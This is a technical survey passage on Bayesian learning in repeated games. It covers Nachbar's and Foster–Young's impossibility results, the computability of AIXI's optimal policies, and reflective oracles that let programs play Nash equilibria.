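Player 1 has a best response among these strategies, whatever weights it gives them. Once either player has defected, player 2 will defect in every later round, so player 1 should defect too. Until then, both have cooperated in every round, so there is only one possible history of each length. Player 1 therefore only has to decide how many rounds to cooperate if player 2 does not defect first, and that number is the t of its own strategy. With the payoffs given earlier and a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating for one more round lowers player 1's payoff by 1 now and raises it by 3 in the next round if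 player 2 is willing to cooperate in both. The extra round is worthwhile if the chance that player 2 is willing is above 1/(0.9 × 3), or about 37%, and sometimes at lower chances if longer cooperation could follow.

If both players' priors give weight to the whole class, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. Then, depending on the priors, either both players cooperate forever or both defect forever from some round on.

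Leike and colleagues note that the class loses its grain of truth if one adds tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. For example, suppose player 1 gives a weight of 20% to tit-for-tat and 80% to π₁, which cooperates once and then defects. Player 1 does best to cooperate in round 1 and defect in round 2. If player 2 also defects in round 2, it is playing π₁, and player 1 should keep defecting. If player 2 cooperates in round 2, it is playing tit-for-tat and will defect in round 3. Player 1 should then cooperate from round 3 on, accepting a payoff of 0 in round 3 to restore cooperation. The table gives discounted average payoffs per round.

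| Player 1's policy | Against tit-for-tat | Against π₁ | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, defect, then adapt | 2.85 | 1.20 | 1.53 |
| Tit-for-tat or π∞ | 3.00 | 1.11 | 1.49 |
| π₀ (always defect) | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| π₁ | 1.47 | 1.20 | 1.25 |

The best policy defects first and later returns to cooperation, which neither tit-for-tat nor any πₜ does, so it lies outside the enlarged class. Tiny weights on the remaining strategies would not change the ranking. The failure depends on the prior, since the best response to equal weights on tit-for-tat and π₁ is π∞. Adding the new policy to the class would also give the players another possible opponent to respond to.

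### Nachbar's theorem: cautious players cannot both predict and optimize

Nachbar asked whether players would have beliefs with a grain of truth if they were simply cautious and kept an open mind about each other. He proved that in many games they cannot. Each player ends up with a strategy that the other had ruled out (Nachbar 1997, the published version of the paper). *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 2003, published in a journal in 2005) gives a stronger and clearer form of the theorem. It starts with a set of strategies for each player, representing what the opponent considers possible, and shows that the following conditions cannot all hold.

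| Condition | Requirement | Reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Learnability | When both players use strategies from the sets, each one's forecasts become accurate, except perhaps in a vanishing share of rounds | Without it, the players may never learn to predict |
| Caution | A set that contains a strategy also contains its trivial variants, such as the one with heads and tails swapped | A player who can recognize a pattern should recognize its mirror image |
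| Symmetry | What one player might do, the other might do too, after a renaming of actions | Neither player takes itself to be the more sophisticated one |
| Purity | For each randomizing strategy, the set contains a deterministic one whose every move has more than some fixed probability under the randomizing one | The deterministic strategy is the simpler of the two |
| Consistency | For every ε above 0, each player has an ε-best response in its own set, which remains one after every history the player considers possible | A player who optimizes need not leave the set |

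Nachbar's theorem covers two-player discounted games in which, in a single round, each player can guarantee a higher expected payoff by randomizing than by any fixed action. In matching pennies, tossing a coin guarantees an expected payoff of ½, while a fixed action guarantees only 0. Rock-paper-scissors and many coordination games also qualify. If the players are impatient enough, the theorem only requires that neither has a weakly dominant action, meaning one that is at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is dominant and guarantees as much as any randomization, so the game meets neither condition and the theorem does not cover the problem with tit-for-tat.

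The proof pairs each strategy with an opponent that defeats it. In matching pennies, for any deterministic strategy s in player 1's set, caution and symmetry imply that player 2's set contains a strategy s′ that always plays the opposite of s. If player 1 plays s against s′, it loses every round. By learnability, player 1 comes to expect further losses with s, although a coin toss would win half the time. So s is not a best response to player 1's belief, and for ε below ½ it is not even an ε-best response. Nachbar calls s′ the "evil twin" of s. In a game where two players win only by choosing different sides, the evil twin of s is s itself, so a player in that game who can learn to predict an opponent with its own strategy is not playing optimally.

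A randomizing strategy does not help player 1. Rational players randomize only between equally good moves, so if a randomizing strategy is a best response, every deterministic strategy that chooses among the same moves is one too. By purity, player 1's set contains such a deterministic strategy, and it has an evil twin. The 1997 paper did not cover players who both randomize and accept an ε-best response. The later paper covers them by showing that if an ε-best response plays each move of the deterministic strategy with probability above ξ, the deterministic strategy falls short of the optimum by at most ε/((1 − γ)ξ). With γ = 0.9 and ξ = 1/3, this bound is 30ε, so the evil twin argument still applies if ε is small.

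Nachbar illustrates the conflict with players of matching pennies who consider only three strategies possible, which are always heads, always tails, and a fair coin toss in every round. None of the three is a best response, because a best response must react to the opponent's moves. Player 1 can react optimally by repeating player 2's first move forever, and player 2 by playing the opposite of player 1's first move forever. If both open with heads, player 1 stays with heads and player 2 switches to tails, so player 1 loses every round from the second on. Player 1 still sees no reason to change, because after seeing both heads and tails it is certain that player 2 is tossing a coin, and every move is equally good against a fair coin.

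If both players tossed a coin in every round, they would satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's condition in this example, since each gives some weight to the other doing so. But coin tossing is not optimal for a player who also gives weight to "always heads" and "always tails". The weights have to be in equilibrium before play begins, and Nachbar takes this to be the theorem's main lesson. He claims only that caution and optimization do not guarantee successful learning, not that learning must fail or is likely to.

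The theorem's most important application to computability is to sets of strategies defined by a limit on complexity. Nachbar notes that caution, symmetry and purity hold for the set of strategies with a memory of k rounds, and for the sets that finite automata or programs can carry out, with or without coin tosses. The programs that always produce a move are countable, so a prior can give each of them some weight, which is enough for learnability. Therefore, in matching pennies, no such program is an ε-best response to such a prior if ε is small. The same reasoning applies to polynomial-time opponents. Fortnow and Whang proved that a program can learn to beat all of them, but it can't itself run in polynomial time, because another polynomial-time program could then compute its moves and always beat it. The statistician Philip Dawid had observed in 1985 that, similarly, a forecaster who allows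 for every random process in a class ends up with a forecasting rule more complicated than any of them.

### Foster and Young: exact indifference has probability zero

Players might still predict each other with beliefs that violate caution or symmetry. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) rules this out for slightly altered games, whatever the players' priors and however they learn from observed actions. The game is matching pennies with a small random amount added to each payoff before play begins. These amounts are drawn independently from a continuous distribution on a narrow interval, and the payoffs then stay fixed. Each player knows its own payoffs but only the distribution of the other's.

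If the interval is narrow enough, then for almost all payoffs, with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other and play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium. This holds whatever the discount factors are. Learning to predict requires only that the average squared error of a player's forecasts for the next round tend to 0, so occasional bad forecasts are allowed.

The reason is clearest for players who care only about the current round. If both forecast accurately, both must randomize, as in the equilibrium of the original game. But a rational player randomizes only if its two moves are exactly equally good.

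Suppose chance has set player 1's payoffs at 1.03 for two heads, 0.98 for two tails, 0.01 if it alone plays heads, and −0.02 if it alone plays tails. If p is player 1's forecast of the chance that player 2 plays heads, player 1 is indifferent when

1.03p + 0.01(1 − p) = −0.02p + 0.98(1 − p),

which gives p = 97/202, or about 0.4802. If player 1's forecast is 0.4803, it must play heads for certain.

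Player 1's forecast would have to equal 97/202 exactly, but it can depend only on player 1's initial beliefs and the history of play. It cannot depend on player 1's own payoffs, because player 2 does not know them and they carry no information about player 2's payoffs. Only finitely many histories are possible after any given number of rounds, so player 1 has only countably many possible forecasts over the whole game. The value required for indifference comes from a continuous range, so the probability that any of these forecasts equals it is zero. James Jordan had used this argument in 1993 to show that short-sighted players cannot learn an equilibrium in which they randomize.

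Patient players are a harder case, because they might settle into predictable patterns that they enforce with threats. Foster and Young show that this can't happen here. If both players predict well, at some point their forecasts become very likely to stay accurate for many rounds, so their expected winnings add up to nearly the total available. Each can secure about half of that total by tossing a coin, so neither can expect much more than half. If one player strongly favored a move during these rounds, the other could exploit this once, toss coins afterwards, and expect clearly more than half. So both must randomize throughout these rounds.

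Player 1 is then indifferent between playing only heads and playing only tails for the next m rounds, with optimal play afterward in either case. If m is large enough for these rounds to carry most of the weight, raising both of player 1's payoffs for heads by the same amount improves the heads plan by more than later rounds can offset. The two plans are therefore equally good at no more than one level of these payoffs, and that level has probability zero under a continuous distribution.

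Foster and Young extend the result to any finite game with payoffs randomly perturbed by independent, normally distributed amounts. In such games, the failure has positive probability for almost all payoffs. These results are consistent with Kalai and Lehrer's, and imply that in the perturbed matching pennies game, at least one player's belief almost always violates absolute continuity.

### Ways around the theorems

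Foster and Young's argument depends on perfect rationality. In the example, a player with a forecast of 0.4803 gains only about 0.0002 by playing heads instead of tails, and a player who ignores such small differences can randomize. Foster and Young (2003) pursued this idea in *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*. Their players hold a hypothesis about each opponent, play an ε-best response to it, test it often against recent actions, and replace it when it fails. These players give up both Bayes' rule and exact optimization. Nachbar's theorem still applies to Bayesian players who settle for an ε-best response.

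Some game theorists had a less demanding notion of what players should learn. John Harsanyi had proposed in 1973 that a player may seem to randomize only because others do not know its exact payoffs. On this view, if player 1 gives player 2 a 48% chance of playing heads, the forecast is good if 48% of the opponents player 1 might be facing, given the history, would play heads. Jordan showed in 1993 that forecasts of this kind converge to Nash equilibria. Foster and Young accept his result but point out that the forecasts are still wrong about almost every actual opponent, because each is certain to play one side. Nachbar allows that in such models players should learn the rule that connects a player's payoffs with its strategy.

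Play can also resemble an equilibrium when neither player predicts the other. In fictitious play, each player assumes that the opponent's future moves will follow the frequencies of its past moves, and responds optimally. In matching pennies, both players' frequencies approach one half, although neither is randomizing. The resemblance can be limited to these frequencies. If two players win only by choosing different sides, each may believe that the other is tossing a coin while they both play heads, then both play tails, and so on, losing every round.

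Nachbar's learnability condition requires players to be able to predict every strategy in the sets. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, shows that convergence to equilibrium requires only that optimal play be learnable. With learnability modified this way, consistency is possible in many of the games Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games. Leike and colleagues had already found a class that contains all computable policies and has a grain of truth despite these theorems.

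## 2015: how far from computable a single optimal agent is

Nachbar's theorem implies that a player who treats every program as a possible opponent needs something more powerful than a program to respond well. In 2015 Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter worked out how much more computing power is needed for AIXI, an idealized agent whose beliefs cover every environment a program can generate. They studied a single agent, but their results also apply to games, because a best response is an optimal policy in a subjective environment.

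### An agent that considers every program

Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 to describe how an agent with unlimited computing power should act in a world it does not know. AIXI predicts with an extension of a method Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Solomonoff's method gives some weight to every program that might be generating the data, favors short programs, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. If the data come from a source with estimable probabilities, the expected squared errors of the forecasts add up to a finite total, even over an infinite sequence.

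AIXI applies this method to environments, which react to an agent's actions. Its belief ξ is a weighted mixture of all lower semicomputable environments ν₁, ν₂, ν₃ and so on:

ξ = w₁ν₁ + w₂ν₂ + w₃ν₃ + …

Each environment has weight 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of its shortest description in a fixed programming language. An environment with a 20-bit description gets 1,024 times the weight of one that needs 30 bits. After each history, AIXI takes an action with the highest optimal value V* in ξ. Calculating this value requires going through all possible futures, choosing the best action at each of the agent's moves and averaging over the percepts that may follow.

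The mixture includes environments that eventually stop sending percepts, because no program can list only those that never stop. ξ is therefore a semimeasure. It is also lower semicomputable, because a program can approximate every term of the sum from below. So ξ belongs to the class of environments it averages over, but its optimal policy is harder to compute than ξ itself.

No program computes AIXI's policy, whichever programming language defines the weights. Suppose one did. A computable environment could then run that program alongside the agent and give reward 0 as long as the agent acts as the program does, and reward 1 in every round from the first deviation onwards. This environment has some positive weight in ξ, say one in a million. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, so in this environment the value it expects from that policy falls towards 0 and eventually below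 one in a million. But the expected value of deviating is always at least one in a million, because every percept has matched this environment's predictions and its weight has therefore not fallen. AIXI would therefore deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its policy.

### Three cases and their levels

Leike and Hutter placed optimal policies in the arithmetical hierarchy in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) and extended the analysis in a later journal version. They distinguish a known computable environment that never stops, a known environment that is only lower semicomputable, and AIXI's mixture. The table gives their results for the definition of value they recommend.

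| The policy is for | Optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| A known computable environment | Δ2 | Δ1 |
| A known semicomputable environment | Δ3, can be Π2-hard | Δ2, can be Σ1-hard |
| AIXI's mixture | Δ3, can be Σ1-hard | Δ2, can be Σ1-hard |

The Δ entries are upper bounds, so some policy of the required quality lies at that level or below. "Π2-hard" is a lower bound, meaning that a program with access to the policy could answer every Π2 question. Leike and Hutter proved the lower bounds for specially constructed environments and, in AIXI's case, for specially chosen programming languages.

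A computable environment that never stops poses the same problem as an opponent whose program is known. A program can compute an ε-optimal policy, but in general it can only approach an exactly optimal one in the limit.

In a semicomputable environment, the value of an action is an expected reward divided by a quantity that includes the probability of the history so far. A program can approximate the numerator and denominator from below, but their ratio is only limit computable, as a rescaled probability is. Both entries in the row are therefore one level higher than for a computable environment.

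AIXI's mixture is itself a semicomputable environment, so the same upper bounds apply. For the lower bound, Leike and Hutter choose a programming language that gives a large weight to one particular environment. This environment behaves like an ordinary mixture until a signal names a program n. If the agent then takes action α, it receives a reward of ½ in every later round. If it takes action β, the environment runs n and sends nothing until n halts, then gives a reward of 1 in every round. The weights make β better by at least ⅛ if n halts, and α better by at least ⅛ if it does not. Any policy within 1/9 of the optimum must therefore choose β exactly when n halts, which solves the halting problem.

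### Ties

When a program can only approximate values in the limit, a tie between two actions can prevent its guesses from converging. Suppose action "left" is worth exactly 0.5, and the program's successive estimates for "right" are 0.6, 0.45, 0.525, 0.4875 and so on, approaching 0.5 from alternate sides. A program that always guesses the action with the higher estimate switches between right and left forever, even though both are optimal.

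Accepting a small loss solves this. The program can start with "left" and switch only when the other action's estimate is ahead by more than 0.05. It switches to "right" at the first estimate, 0.6, and never switches back, because "left" is never ahead by more than 0.05 after that. For any estimates that converge, this rule eventually settles on an action at most 0.05 worse than the best one. Losses from successive decisions can add up, so the margin has to be smaller than the total loss the agent accepts. With a discount factor of 0.9, a tenth of that total is small enough.

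Leike and Hutter's proof of Π2-hardness shows how difficult it can be to detect an exact tie. In a simplified version, the environment secretly draws an input 0, 1, 2 and so on with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Action β gives reward 1 in every round. Action α does too, but only once program n has halted on the secret input, and if n never halts, no percept arrives. The value of α is therefore the total probability of the inputs on which n halts. If n halts on every input except 9, α has value 1 − 1/1,024, or about 0.999, and β is better. The two actions tie only if n halts on every input, and whether it does is a Π2 question. An agent that prefers α in a tie chooses α exactly when n halts on every input, so computing its choice for every n would decide that question.

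The result depends on this preference, because always choosing β is also optimal here and easy to compute. But in a variant of the environment, the result holds however the agent breaks ties. Each action has its own test, and the two tests never both fail for the same n. An optimal policy must avoid the action whose test fails, and for suitable tests no limit-computable policy does so for every n. The proof uses the same argument that showed that no program separates the sets A and B in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but applies it to programs with a halting oracle.

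### What happens to rewards if percepts stop

AIXI's original definition made it even harder to compute. Hutter's 2005 book defined value as the probability-weighted sum of rewards over all histories that reach a fixed horizon, in the limit as that horizon grows. This "iterative" value function follows naturally from the way game-playing programs search ahead. But if the environment may stop sending percepts, the function counts only the rewards in histories that go on forever.

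Suppose action α gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while action β gives a reward of 0.01 and then 0 in every later round. With discount factor 0.9, the discounted reward is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for α and 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 for β. The iterative value function gives α a value of 0, because no history continues after it, so the agent chooses β and loses 99% of the reward it could have had. The recursive value function, which is the one used in the table above, counts every reward the agent receives, even if the environment later ends. The two functions agree if the environment never ends.

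The recursive function is also easier to approximate. Rewards are never negative, so under it, looking further ahead can only add to the total. Under the iterative function, looking further ahead can also remove rewards already counted, because a history that reached the earlier horizon may end before the new one. Computing the iterative value therefore takes an additional limit, which puts optimal policies at Δ4 and ε-optimal policies at Δ3. For some programming languages, even an ε-optimal iterative AIXI is Π2-hard, so it is not limit computable.

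Changing the value function thus lowers the level from Δ4 to Δ3, and accepting an ε-optimal policy lowers it further to Δ2. The main result of the 2015 paper is that AIXI has limit-computable ε-optimal versions with an infinite horizon. The loss ε can shrink to 0 over time at any computable rate.

The journal version uses the recursive function throughout but still states that AIXI is not limit computable. For exactly optimal policies under that function, its lower bound is only Σ1-hardness, which a limit-computable policy can also have. The proofs therefore don't settle whether exactly optimal recursive AIXI is limit computable. It is if AIXI's actions tie only finitely many times, because a program can then store a choice for each tie.

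The recursive function in effect treats the end of percepts as the agent's death, with no further reward. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also describes missing probability as death. But a program in the mixture may have only stopped making predictions, which gives the agent no reason to expect death. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) therefore treat missing probability as ignorance about what comes next and assign it the value of the worst possible continuation.

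If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation gives no reward, so both interpretations give the same value. Otherwise they can rank policies differently. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance each time of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Round t has weight 2⁻ᵗ. Always choosing action 1 has value 1. Always choosing action 2 has value 2/3 if the end means death, but 4/3 if the agent assumes it would still receive the minimum reward of 1 in every remaining round. Wyeth and Hutter show that the pessimistic values can be easier to approximate, though they do not claim that ignorance justifies such pessimism. The easier approximation does not directly improve the result for ε-optimal AIXI, which only needs limit-computable values.

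### What limit computability can guide

The demand that an ideal agent be limit computable comes from the 2015 paper, in which Leike and Hutter call any other model "useless to guide practical research". Yet limit computability doesn't constrain any guess that anyone will ever see, because a converging program still converges to the same policy if we replace its first 10¹⁰⁰ guesses with random actions. For the programming languages in which ε-optimal AIXI is Σ1-hard, there is also no computable rule for how long to wait for convergence.

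Strict computability can be just as uninformative. An agent with a fixed, finite lifetime faces only finitely many possible histories, so some program contains a complete table of its best actions, even if nobody can find it. Leike and Hutter avoid this trivial answer by requiring a single program that works for every lifetime.

The criterion has been more useful for choosing between definitions than for building agents. Leike and Hutter adopted the recursive value function mainly because it is easier to compute, and it also corrects the iterative function's failure to maximize expected reward. In 2011, before anyone had determined these levels, Joel Veness and co-authors published a working approximation of AIXI that restricted the agent's beliefs to a much smaller class of environments.

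A limit-computable agent can also have stronger guarantees than AIXI. AIXI learns what its own policy leads to, but it may never try an action that would have turned out better. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp addresses this by exploring whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which shrinks over time. Leike and Hutter construct a limit-computable version whose average shortfall from the optimal value tends to 0 with probability 1 in every computable environment, provided that the effective horizon grows slowly enough, a condition that geometric discounting meets. This guarantee covers the limit policy but not the guesses that a running program would follow.

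### Why AIXI cannot represent another AIXI

AIXI assumes that its environment is lower semicomputable, but an environment that contains a second AIXI generally isn't. Suppose agent 2 is an AIXI that receives agent 1's actions as percepts, and agent 1 sees agent 2's moves. Agent 1's subjective environment always produces another percept, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts sum to 1. If a program could approximate each probability from below, it could also bound each from above by subtracting its lower bounds on the others from 1, and so compute them all to any precision. It could then compute AIXI's next move after any history, which no program can do. If agent 1 is also an AIXI, its beliefs therefore give no weight to the environment it is in. The same applies to ε-optimal versions of AIXI in the programming languages that make them uncomputable.

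Enlarging the class of environments does not solve the problem. If environments may use a halting oracle, the class includes worlds that contain a limit-computable ε-optimal AIXI. But no program with a halting oracle can compute the optimal policy of an agent whose beliefs cover this larger class, because an environment with the same oracle could run the program and reward only deviations from its choices. The new agent's beliefs therefore exclude worlds that contain another agent like it. The same happens with each stronger oracle of this kind. Settling for ε-best responses does not help in general either, because Nachbar's argument for matching pennies also works for programs with a halting oracle.

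Leike describes this as typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers. If two agents consider each other, each would therefore have to be more powerful than the other. The proof relies on an environment that computes the agent's next action before setting the reward, which is possible whenever the agent's policy is deterministic and the environment can compute that policy.

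## 2015: oracles that answer questions about themselves

A halting oracle, however strong, does not let an agent predict other agents as powerful as itself. In April 2015, *New papers on reflective oracles and agents*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced two papers, mostly by authors who worked there, that describe an oracle without this limit. This reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may call the same oracle, and it avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as twisting the endless hierarchy of oracles back on itself.

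The first of the two papers, *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015), concerns games. It begins with matching pennies between two deterministic programs that have unlimited computing power and know each other's code. If each could predict the other, player 1 would copy player 2's move and player 2 would avoid player 1's, which is impossible. Game theory avoids this contradiction by letting players randomize, but it treats players as a special kind of object, specified separately from the rest of the world. The paper's aim was to let a player treat its opponents as an ordinary part of its environment.

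Taylor (writing as jessicata, 2015) recounts in *Forum Digest* that Fallenstein first tried to let agents predict each other with a truth predicate for logical sentences. Christiano then suggested using programs instead.

### The questions and the permitted answers

A query consists of a program M, an input x and a rational number p between 0 and 1. It asks, roughly, whether M outputs 1 on input x with probability above p. The oracle answers 1 for yes and 0 for no. M may toss coins and may call the oracle too. The oracle is reflective if its answers to all queries meet two conditions:

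- If M outputs 1 on x with probability greater than p, the answer is certain to be 1.
- If M outputs 0 on x with probability greater than 1 − p, the answer is certain to be 0.

Suppose M tosses a fair coin and outputs 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The oracle must answer 1 if p is 0.4 and 0 if p is 0.6. If p is 0.5, neither condition applies, and the oracle may answer 1 with any probability. Separate calls give independent answers, even to the same query, so the oracle's probability of answering 1 to each query describes it completely.

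### A program that does the opposite

Stephen Kleene proved that a program can contain a copy of its own text. We can therefore write a program L that queries the oracle about whether L outputs 1 with probability above ½. L then outputs 0 if the oracle answers 1, and 1 if the oracle answers 0.

Let q be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to this query. L then outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

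- If q is less than ½, L outputs 1 with probability above ½, so the oracle must always answer 1. Then q is 1, a contradiction.
- If q is greater than ½, L outputs 1 with probability below ½, so the oracle must always answer 0. Then q is 0, again a contradiction.
- If q is ½, L outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and the oracle may randomize as it does.

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer L's query with a fair coin toss. An oracle that always gave the same answer would fail, because L would output the opposite. A random answer avoids this problem because L reverses only the answer it receives on a given run, while the conditions concern L's probabilities. Even if L calls the oracle 1,001 times and outputs the opposite of the majority answer, the same three cases leave only q = ½.

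If a program outputs whatever the oracle answers, it outputs 1 with probability q, and the two conditions allow q to be 0, ½ or 1. The conditions can therefore have several solutions, which matters when programs play games.

### Matching pennies between two programs

Let 1 stand for heads and 0 for tails. Player 1 wins if the pennies match, so its program queries the oracle on whether player 2's program outputs 1 with probability above ½, and plays the oracle's answer. Player 2's program makes the same query about player 1's program and plays the opposite of the answer. Each program makes a single oracle call and stops, without simulating the other, so there is no infinite regress.

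Let a and b be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 play heads. Suppose b is above ½. Then the oracle's answer leads player 1 to expect heads and play heads, so a is 1. Player 2 therefore also expects heads and plays tails, so b is 0. If b is below ½, then a is 0, player 2 plays heads, and b is 1. Both cases are contradictory, so b is ½. Then a must also be ½, because b would be 0 if a were above ½ and 1 if a were below ½. The two programs therefore play the game's only Nash equilibrium.

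These two programs suit only matching pennies. Fallenstein and colleagues give a rule for any one-shot game whose payoffs are rational numbers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For a player with two actions, let u(1) and u(0) be the expected payoffs of the actions when the other players' programs choose as they do. An auxiliary program E outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2.

E outputs 1 with probability above ½ exactly when action 1 is better, so the player asks the oracle whether that probability is above ½ and plays the answer. E doesn't need the expected payoffs in advance. It runs the game once with its player's action set to 1 and once with it set to 0, then tosses a coin weighted by the difference in payoffs. In matching pennies, player 1's auxiliary program outputs 1 with probability b, so the general rule reduces to the program above. A player with more actions compares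 the first two, then the better of those with the third, and so on.

The rule follows causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes. When a player evaluates its own actions, it holds the other programs' choices fixed, even if one of those programs is an exact copy of the player. It therefore defects against its copy in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on their queries. If one of a player's two actions is better, a reflective oracle must give the answer that selects it, and if the two are equally good, it may give any answer. A set of randomizing strategies is an equilibrium under the same conditions.

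The oracle also provides the exact probabilities with which an indifferent player must randomize, which the player's own rewards cannot determine. In Foster and Young's altered matching pennies, player 1 is indifferent only if player 2 plays heads with probability 97/202. If the game's payoffs are written into the programs, player 2's query gives the oracle access to player 1's program and payoffs, and the oracle must answer "heads" with probability exactly 97/202. This is consistent with Foster and Young's theorem because the players in the theorem do not know each other's payoffs.

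### How the oracle selects an equilibrium

In a coordination game, the conditions do not determine the oracle's answers. Suppose two players each choose left or right, and each gets 1 if both choose left, ½ if both choose right, and 0 otherwise. If player 2 chooses left with probability b, player 1's expected payoff is b from left and (1 − b)/2 from right, so left is better when b is above 1/3 and right is better when b is below 1/3. The same holds for player 2 with the roles exchanged. Three kinds of oracle satisfy the conditions in this game.

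| Probability that the oracle answers "left" to each player | Resulting play | Expected payoff of each player |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | both always choose left | 1 |
| 0 | both always choose right | 1/2 |
| 1/3 | both randomize independently | 1/3 |

The definition gives no reason to prefer the first oracle, so two perfectly rational players may end up with a third of the payoff they could have had. Neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

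Each row of the table corresponds to an actual reflective oracle. The existence theorem in *Reflective Oracles* allows one to fix the answers to some queries and find an oracle that is reflective on all the others. Fixing the answer "right" to both players' queries gives the second row. Since both choosing right is an equilibrium, the oracle is reflective on those two queries as well. The same argument works for every equilibrium of every game with rational payoffs.

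jessicata calls this a one-to-one correspondence between oracles and equilibria, but that is too strong. One oracle selects an equilibrium for every game at once, so many different oracles produce the same equilibrium in any particular game. An oracle need not even be uniform. If two pairs of programs play the coordination game above but differ in their code, their queries are different, and the same oracle may send one pair left and the other right.

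The oracle selects the equilibrium, without negotiation or learning by the players. Wyeth and colleagues describe this as selecting a commonly known fixed point of the players' beliefs about each other. It works only if all players call the same oracle, an assumption that later researchers question.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

A reflective oracle must answer every query about every program consistently, whereas consistent answers for one game are easy to find. Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional extension of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that such an oracle exists. John Nash used the finite-dimensional theorem in 1950 to prove that equilibria exist.

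The theorem concerns set-valued maps, which assign to each point of a space a set of points in that space. A fixed point is a point that belongs to the set assigned to it. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. A fixed point exists if the space is compact and convex, every assigned set is non-empty and convex, and the map has a closed graph. A closed graph means that if a sequence of pairs (x, y) converges, and y is in the set assigned to x for every pair, then the same is true of the limit.

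The program L gives the simplest example. The space is the interval from 0 to 1, and a point q is a proposed probability that the oracle answers 1. The map assigns to q the set of answers that the conditions would permit if the oracle behaved as proposed. For q below ½ this set contains only 1, for q above ½ it contains only 0, and for q = ½ it is the whole interval, so the only fixed point is ½. The theorem applies because the oracle may randomize at equality. If it had to answer with certainty, the set for ½ would be {0, 1}, which is not convex, and there would be no fixed point.

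In the full proof, a point of the space consists of two infinite lists of numbers between 0 and 1. The first list contains the numbers query(M, p), each a proposed probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query about M and p. The second contains the numbers eval(M), each a proposed probability that M outputs 1. Any input and whatever M has stored so far count as part of M's initial state, so a program that has taken one step is another program on the list.

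The map assigns to each such point all the points (query′, eval′) that meet two requirements. query′(M, p) must be 1 if eval(M) is above p and 0 if eval(M) is below p, and can be anything if eval(M) equals p. The requirement on eval′(M) depends on M's first step.

| First step of M | Required eval′(M) |
|---|---|
| Continue as program N | eval(N) |
| Toss a coin; continue as N with probability r, otherwise as N′ | r · eval(N) + (1 − r) · eval(N′) |
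| Call the oracle about (M′, p); continue as N if it answers 1, otherwise as N′ | q · eval(N) + (1 − q) · eval(N′), where q = query(M′, p) |
| Stop with output 1 | 1 |
| Stop with output 0 | 0 |
| Stop with any other output | anything |

The theorem's conditions hold. The space is compact and convex, and each requirement allows either a single number or the whole interval, so the sets are non-empty and convex. The graph is closed because the formulas in the table are continuous and a sequence that converges to a number above p is eventually above p.

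At a fixed point, the primed and unprimed lists can be the same, so eval(M) agrees with what M does at its first step, its second and so on. By induction, eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within T steps, for every T, and at most 1 minus the probability that M outputs 0 within T steps. In the limit,

P(M outputs 1) ≤ eval(M) ≤ 1 − P(M outputs 0).

If M outputs 1 with probability above p, then eval(M) is above p, and the oracle answers 1. If M outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p, then eval(M) is below p, and the oracle answers 0. The list of query numbers therefore describes a reflective oracle.

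The proof does not show how to find a fixed point. Applying the map repeatedly need not lead to one. For L, starting with q = 0 gives 1, then 0 again, and so on forever. In general, a program cannot apply the map even once, because it would have to determine whether eval(M) exactly equals p for infinitely many queries. Leike and colleagues also point out that the proof uses the axiom of choice. According to Wyeth and colleagues, the oracle's probabilities seemed as if they might lie outside the arithmetical hierarchy until the 2016 algorithm approached a reflective oracle step by step.

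For a finite set of queries, though, the 2015 paper gives a procedure for finding suitable answers. The programs may call the oracle only on queries in the set, at most B times each. For n queries, the paper constructs a game with n(2B + 1) players, and every equilibrium of this game supplies suitable answers. Each query has a main player, whose probability of choosing 1 serves as the oracle's probability of answering 1. Choosing 0 gives this player a payoff of p, the query's threshold, while choosing 1 gives an expected payoff equal to the probability that the query's program outputs 1. The main player therefore prefers 1 exactly when a reflective oracle would have to answer 1.

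The game includes the other players because a program may repeat a query and receive independent answers. Each main player has B "copy" players, and a variant of matching pennies against an auxiliary player forces every copy to randomize exactly as its main player does. The game for L alone has three players, and a game for a hundred queries with up to ten calls each has 2,100. Any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria will then find the answers, but finding equilibria is difficult.

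### Programs that never answer

The oracle cannot just report whether a program runs forever, because a program could ask about itself and then do the opposite of what the oracle reports, as Fallenstein explained in the forum post *Multibit reflective oracles*. Randomized answers would not resolve every such case. For example, a program could repeatedly ask whether it halts with probability above ½, and stop at the first "no". If "no" has any chance of being the answer, the program halts with probability 1, so the answer must always be "yes". But then the program never halts, so the answer must always be "no".

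Reflective oracles avoid this because they answer questions about a program's output, and the conditions don't restrict their answers when the program outputs nothing. Suppose the program instead keeps asking whether it outputs 1 with probability above ½, and outputs 1 as soon as the oracle answers 0. If the oracle had any chance of answering 0, the program would output 1 with probability 1, which would require the oracle to always answer 1. The oracle must therefore always answer 1, so the program runs forever and outputs nothing. Neither condition then applies, so the oracle may keep answering 1.

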